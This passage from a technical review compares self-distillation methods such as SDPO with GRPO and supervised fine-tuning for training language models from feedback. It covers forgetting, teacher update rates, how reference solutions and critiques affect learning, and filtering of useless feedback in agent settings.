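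However, the 48.8 score is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues describe training and testing on the same 131 problems, with half of the unit tests used for feedback and the full set used to measure the result. Their experiments on science questions and tool use did hold out test questions. In those experiments, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The self-teacher received no written feedback, only the model's own successful answers.

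Part of SDPO's gain over GRPO comes from identifying where an answer went wrong. When the researchers gave every token in an answer the average of that answer's SDPO advantages, accuracy fell but remained above GRPO's.

### Small models and moving teachers

SDPO relies on how well a model can use feedback in its prompt, which small models do poorly. Its lead over GRPO was slight for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, an older model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped Qwen3 0.6B and slightly hurt Qwen3 8B.

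A self-teacher that always uses the student's latest parameters is unstable, because it takes on the student's errors and then trains the student on them. In Hübotter and colleagues' test, the student reached 36.1% at best with such a teacher, and training eventually diverged. Moving the teacher's parameters just 1% of the way towards the student's at each step prevented the divergence, and the student reached 49.3%.

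The best rate for updating the teacher seems to depend on the task. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) trained two models on five tasks in 1,200 runs. Updating the teacher faster generally helped up to a point and then hurt, and that point differed between tasks and models. This may explain why some earlier papers favoured a frozen teacher and others a moving one.

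### Does training on one's own text prevent forgetting?

In the LiveCodeBench experiment, the average score on unrelated tests fell by 2.1 points with SFT, 1.7 with GRPO and 1.1 with SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues take this as evidence that on-policy training avoids catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. The ranking fits that interpretation, but the differences are small, and SFT did best of the three at following instructions.

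The idea that on-policy training is safer draws heavily on two papers from 2025. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with SFT. In a navigation task, the model was trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT.

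SFT's failure may have come more from the data than the loss. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduces the failure and suggests that the model had learned a brittle link between one fixed prompt template and its actions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a very simple model, that SFT generalizes to new problems if its data sufficiently cover the methods needed to solve them. A set of critiques usually concerns many different prompts, so the template problem may be less severe for SFT on revisions.

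The other paper, *RL's Razor* (2025), is about forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science and tool use, and found that GRPO preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT when both had learned the new task equally well. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

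In the image experiment, the network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused less. So forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, and on-policy sampling is one way to limit that movement. Lightly revising the model's own text may be another, as the image-reading experiment in the last section suggests.

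### Four tasks in a row

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim that self-distillation shares GRPO's resistance to forgetting. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. SDPO with a frozen self-teacher learned quickly, raising accuracy on AIME problems from 32.7% to 56.4% in the mathematics stage, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But after all four stages, SDPO's AIME score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO ended above the original model in every category. With a self-teacher that moved 5% of the way to the student at each step, SDPO collapsed after the third task.

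Their explanation is that a reward scores all correct answers equally, while a self-teacher given one particular solution favors that one. Suppose that, in the Apollo example, 0.15 of the 0.35 probability for other answers belongs to a correct paraphrase of the revision, so that correct answers have a total probability of 0.20. The smallest change that makes the model always correct keeps their proportions, giving the revision 0.25 and the paraphrase 0.75. The KL divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.20), or 1.61. If the self-teacher instead puts all the probability on the revision, the divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.00. Both resulting models are always correct, but the second should forget more under Shenfeld and colleagues' rule.

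Wang and colleagues prove that matching a self-teacher requires changing the model at least as much as the smallest change that gives the same success rate, and usually more. The theorem compares SDPO with an ideal that GRPO only approximates, so it doesn't prove that GRPO forgets less. Their measurements support that more directly, since SDPO changed both the parameters and the answers more than GRPO did. Averaging the parameters from before and after the mathematics stage undid much of the harm. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it raised the score from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%.

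The evidence on whose answers to score is also mixed. Zuin and colleagues compared scoring the student's own answers with scoring answers that the self-teacher wrote after reading a reference solution. The choice changed retention by a median of less than one point. It affected learning only when the task contradicted the model's habits, as when "down" on a map meant "left" or numbers were in base nine. On those tasks, scoring the self-teacher's answers added a median of eight points. A student that always counts in base ten rarely begins a base-nine solution, so scoring its own answers gives it little practice. The same might hold for critiques of ingrained habits, in which case a written revision would teach the model more than rescoring its own answer.

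Ordinary SFT on the reference solutions improved performance the most on most tasks, but it usually lowered scores on general benchmarks by 3 to 21 points. For the same improvement on a task, most forms of self-distillation preserved more of the model's general performance than SFT did.

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) found that the source of the text mattered somewhat more. After training on chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B lost about 6.6 points on general benchmarks with off-policy methods, 4.5 with on-policy self-distillation, and only 1.4 when the self-teacher wrote selected parts of the student's answers. With Qwen3-4B, the methods barely differed.

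### A solution can be too helpful

What the self-teacher reads affects the result at least as much as the loss does. Hübotter and colleagues varied it on LiveCodeBench in somewhat shorter runs:

| What the self-teacher read | Its accuracy before training | The student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful answer by the student | 42.4% | 42.6% |
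| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the attempt under review | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Written feedback alone did no better than GRPO's 41.2% in the main experiment. It helped mainly when paired with a successful answer. Adding the faulty attempt made results worse, because the self-teacher then tended to repeat it.

Showing a model the full solution can do serious harm in mathematics. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard problems. Without help, it got 30% right, with answers that averaged 13,054 tokens and contained about 180 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the solution in its prompt, which removed the need for hesitation, it got 98% right in an average of 1,873 tokens, with about nine such words.

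Kim and colleagues then ran SFT on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on the unaided answers changed little, but training on those written with the solution in view cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 20.2%. After the latter training, the model wrote as if it had seen the solution and no longer routinely checked its work. A filter like ILF's unit tests would have passed all the training answers, because they were all correct.

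Scoring the model's own text didn't prevent this. SDPO with full solutions lowered performance on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Leaving the solution's working out of the self-teacher's prompt only reduced the drop. In chemistry, however, SDPO made answers much shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow range of problems rewards confident shortcuts, while a wide range requires the model to detect errors as it works.

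### Why a critique can be better than the solution

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B solve mathematics problems in numbered steps. The self-teacher read either a reference solution or a 32-billion-parameter critic's comments on each step. On new problems, accuracy averaged over 12 attempts was 30.6% with the reference solution and 35.8% with the critique, compared with 19.7% for GRPO.

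The token advantages suggest why. A reference solution may use different notation or take a different route, so the self-teacher disagreed with the student at almost every token, even when the student's answer was entirely correct. Training then changed the student's phrasing along with its mistakes, much as training on fresh answers by a stronger model changed Llama's style in the CLAIR experiments. With the step-by-step critique, the disagreement was concentrated just after the error, and correct steps became more likely.

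This depended on how the critic wrote. If it said that a step was correct without repeating it, the self-teacher again disagreed with the student's correct tokens. Kara and Ersoy therefore told the critic to copy correct steps word for word and rewrite only the faulty ones. Such a critique is a light revision with comments, so fidelity matters as much as it does for a training target. Because the critic left out the error, copying could help here even though showing the self-teacher the whole attempt hurt performance on LiveCodeBench.

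The experiment was small, with 282 training problems and 30 test problems, so 5.27 points amounts to about 19 of 360 answers. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on those same 30 problems. The critic had the reference solution in its prompt, so the result concerns how to present the solution's content and doesn't show that a critic could work without it. When the student's attempt was hopeless, the critic wrote a complete solution, and the advantages again resembled those for the reference.

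### Predicting the gain before training

Testing every kind of feedback by training on it is expensive. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, propose a shortcut. Before training, measure how much better the self-teacher does than the student. In their experiments, the student's eventual improvement was close to a straight-line function of this gap:

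$$\text{improvement} \approx a + b \times \text{gap}$$

For Qwen3-8B with six kinds of context on LiveCodeBench, $a$ was about zero and $b$ was 1.49, and the line explained 95% of the variation. The predicted improvement for a student whose self-teacher starts ten points ahead is thus nearly 15 points. The student can overtake the initial self-teacher because the two improve together. Four sizes of Qwen3, given the same kind of context, fell on almost the same line.

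For Olmo 3 7B, however, $b$ was only 0.66, so a developer would need to do some training runs to find the slope for each model family. Judging by the reported statistics, Olmo's line appears to be fitted to just three points.

Other results fit the law poorly. In Hübotter and colleagues' table above, two self-teachers with nearly the same accuracy, 42.4% and 42.5%, produced students almost six points apart. All four rows use the same model and benchmark, yet a straight line through them explains only a little over half of the variation. Kim and colleagues' self-teacher scored 98% where the student scored 30%, yet training with full solutions made the student worse. The accuracy gap measures how much the extra text helps the self-teacher, not whether the student can learn to do as well without it. The law may be useful for discarding feedback that doesn't help even the self-teacher, but it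 is less reliable for choosing among kinds of feedback that do.

### Agents that learn from consequences

An agent that uses software tools gets another kind of feedback, the output of each action. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle customer requests in a simulated shop. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one of four attempts succeeded.

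| Training | Information used | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.2% | 35.7% |
| SDPO | Tool outputs | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| SDPO | Tool outputs, correct outcomes and success labels | 22.5% | 30.6% |
| GRPO | Rewards | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| SDPO-style loss and feedback prediction | Tool outputs | 38.7% | 43.2% |

SDPO gained little from tool outputs, and with fuller information it ended below the untrained model. Guo and colleagues don't establish why. The self-teacher may have used facts an agent doesn't have until later, as with the mathematics solutions. SDPO also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 34.4% to 31.0%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged.

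A tool's output shows what an action did, not what the agent should have done. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained the model to predict the output of each action, much like critique prediction in the last section. This gave the results in the last row and did not lower the MMLU-Pro score. The smaller model fell to 20.1% when trained on prediction alone, so prediction works only as a side task.

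Their experiments also count against the predictive law. When the weight on prediction was increased, the self-teacher's score fell from 49.1% to 46.7%, but the student's rose from 36.5% to 38.7%.

### Wrong feedback and useless feedback

SDPO's loss uses the self-teacher's output as the target, even if the feedback is mistaken. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* that this kind of training often became unstable, with answers abruptly getting shorter partway through. Their method, FIRE, trains on correct answers with a form of SFT and keeps self-distillation for incorrect ones. It also limits how strongly feedback can influence training at each token, with a low limit where the student is confident and a higher one where it is unsure.

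If the feedback's push exceeds the limit, FIRE rescores the answer repeatedly, leaving out one part of the feedback each time. It then reduces the influence of the parts that made the most difference. In the `range` example, the push is about 0.28 and the limit is about 0.31, so FIRE would leave that correction unchanged.

With Qwen2.5 1.5B, FIRE averaged 67.0% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 60.7% for standard self-distillation. FIRE makes training steadier, but it doesn't determine which feedback is true. It can weaken a correct critique that requires a large change and let through a wrong one that requires a small change.

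Feedback can also be correct but not worth learning from. In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to advise Gemini and Claude models, whose parameters stayed fixed. Suppose the larger model searches for flights reliably but sometimes books with the wrong passenger number. Advice to look up the number would fix the failure. More detailed advice about searching would be sensible but would change nothing, and training the small model on it would still alter parameters that affect its other advice.

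They prove in a simple model how this can limit learning. For example, useful corrections might teach the advisor to choose the better of two pieces of advice 80% of the time, while corrections that make no difference teach it to choose each equally often. The advisor then chooses the better advice 67% of the time if training settles with half its signal from each kind, and 75% of the time if only a fifth comes from the useless corrections. As the advisor improves, the failures it can prevent become rarer, so useless corrections make up a growing share of the data.

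Agrawal and colleagues therefore keep a correction only if the original advice noticeably changed the probability the advisor assigned to the larger model's response, or if the advisor had given no advice. Across two benchmarks, this beat training on an equal number of randomly chosen corrections by 2.5 to 4.9 points, and GRPO alone by 3.9 to 6.4 points.
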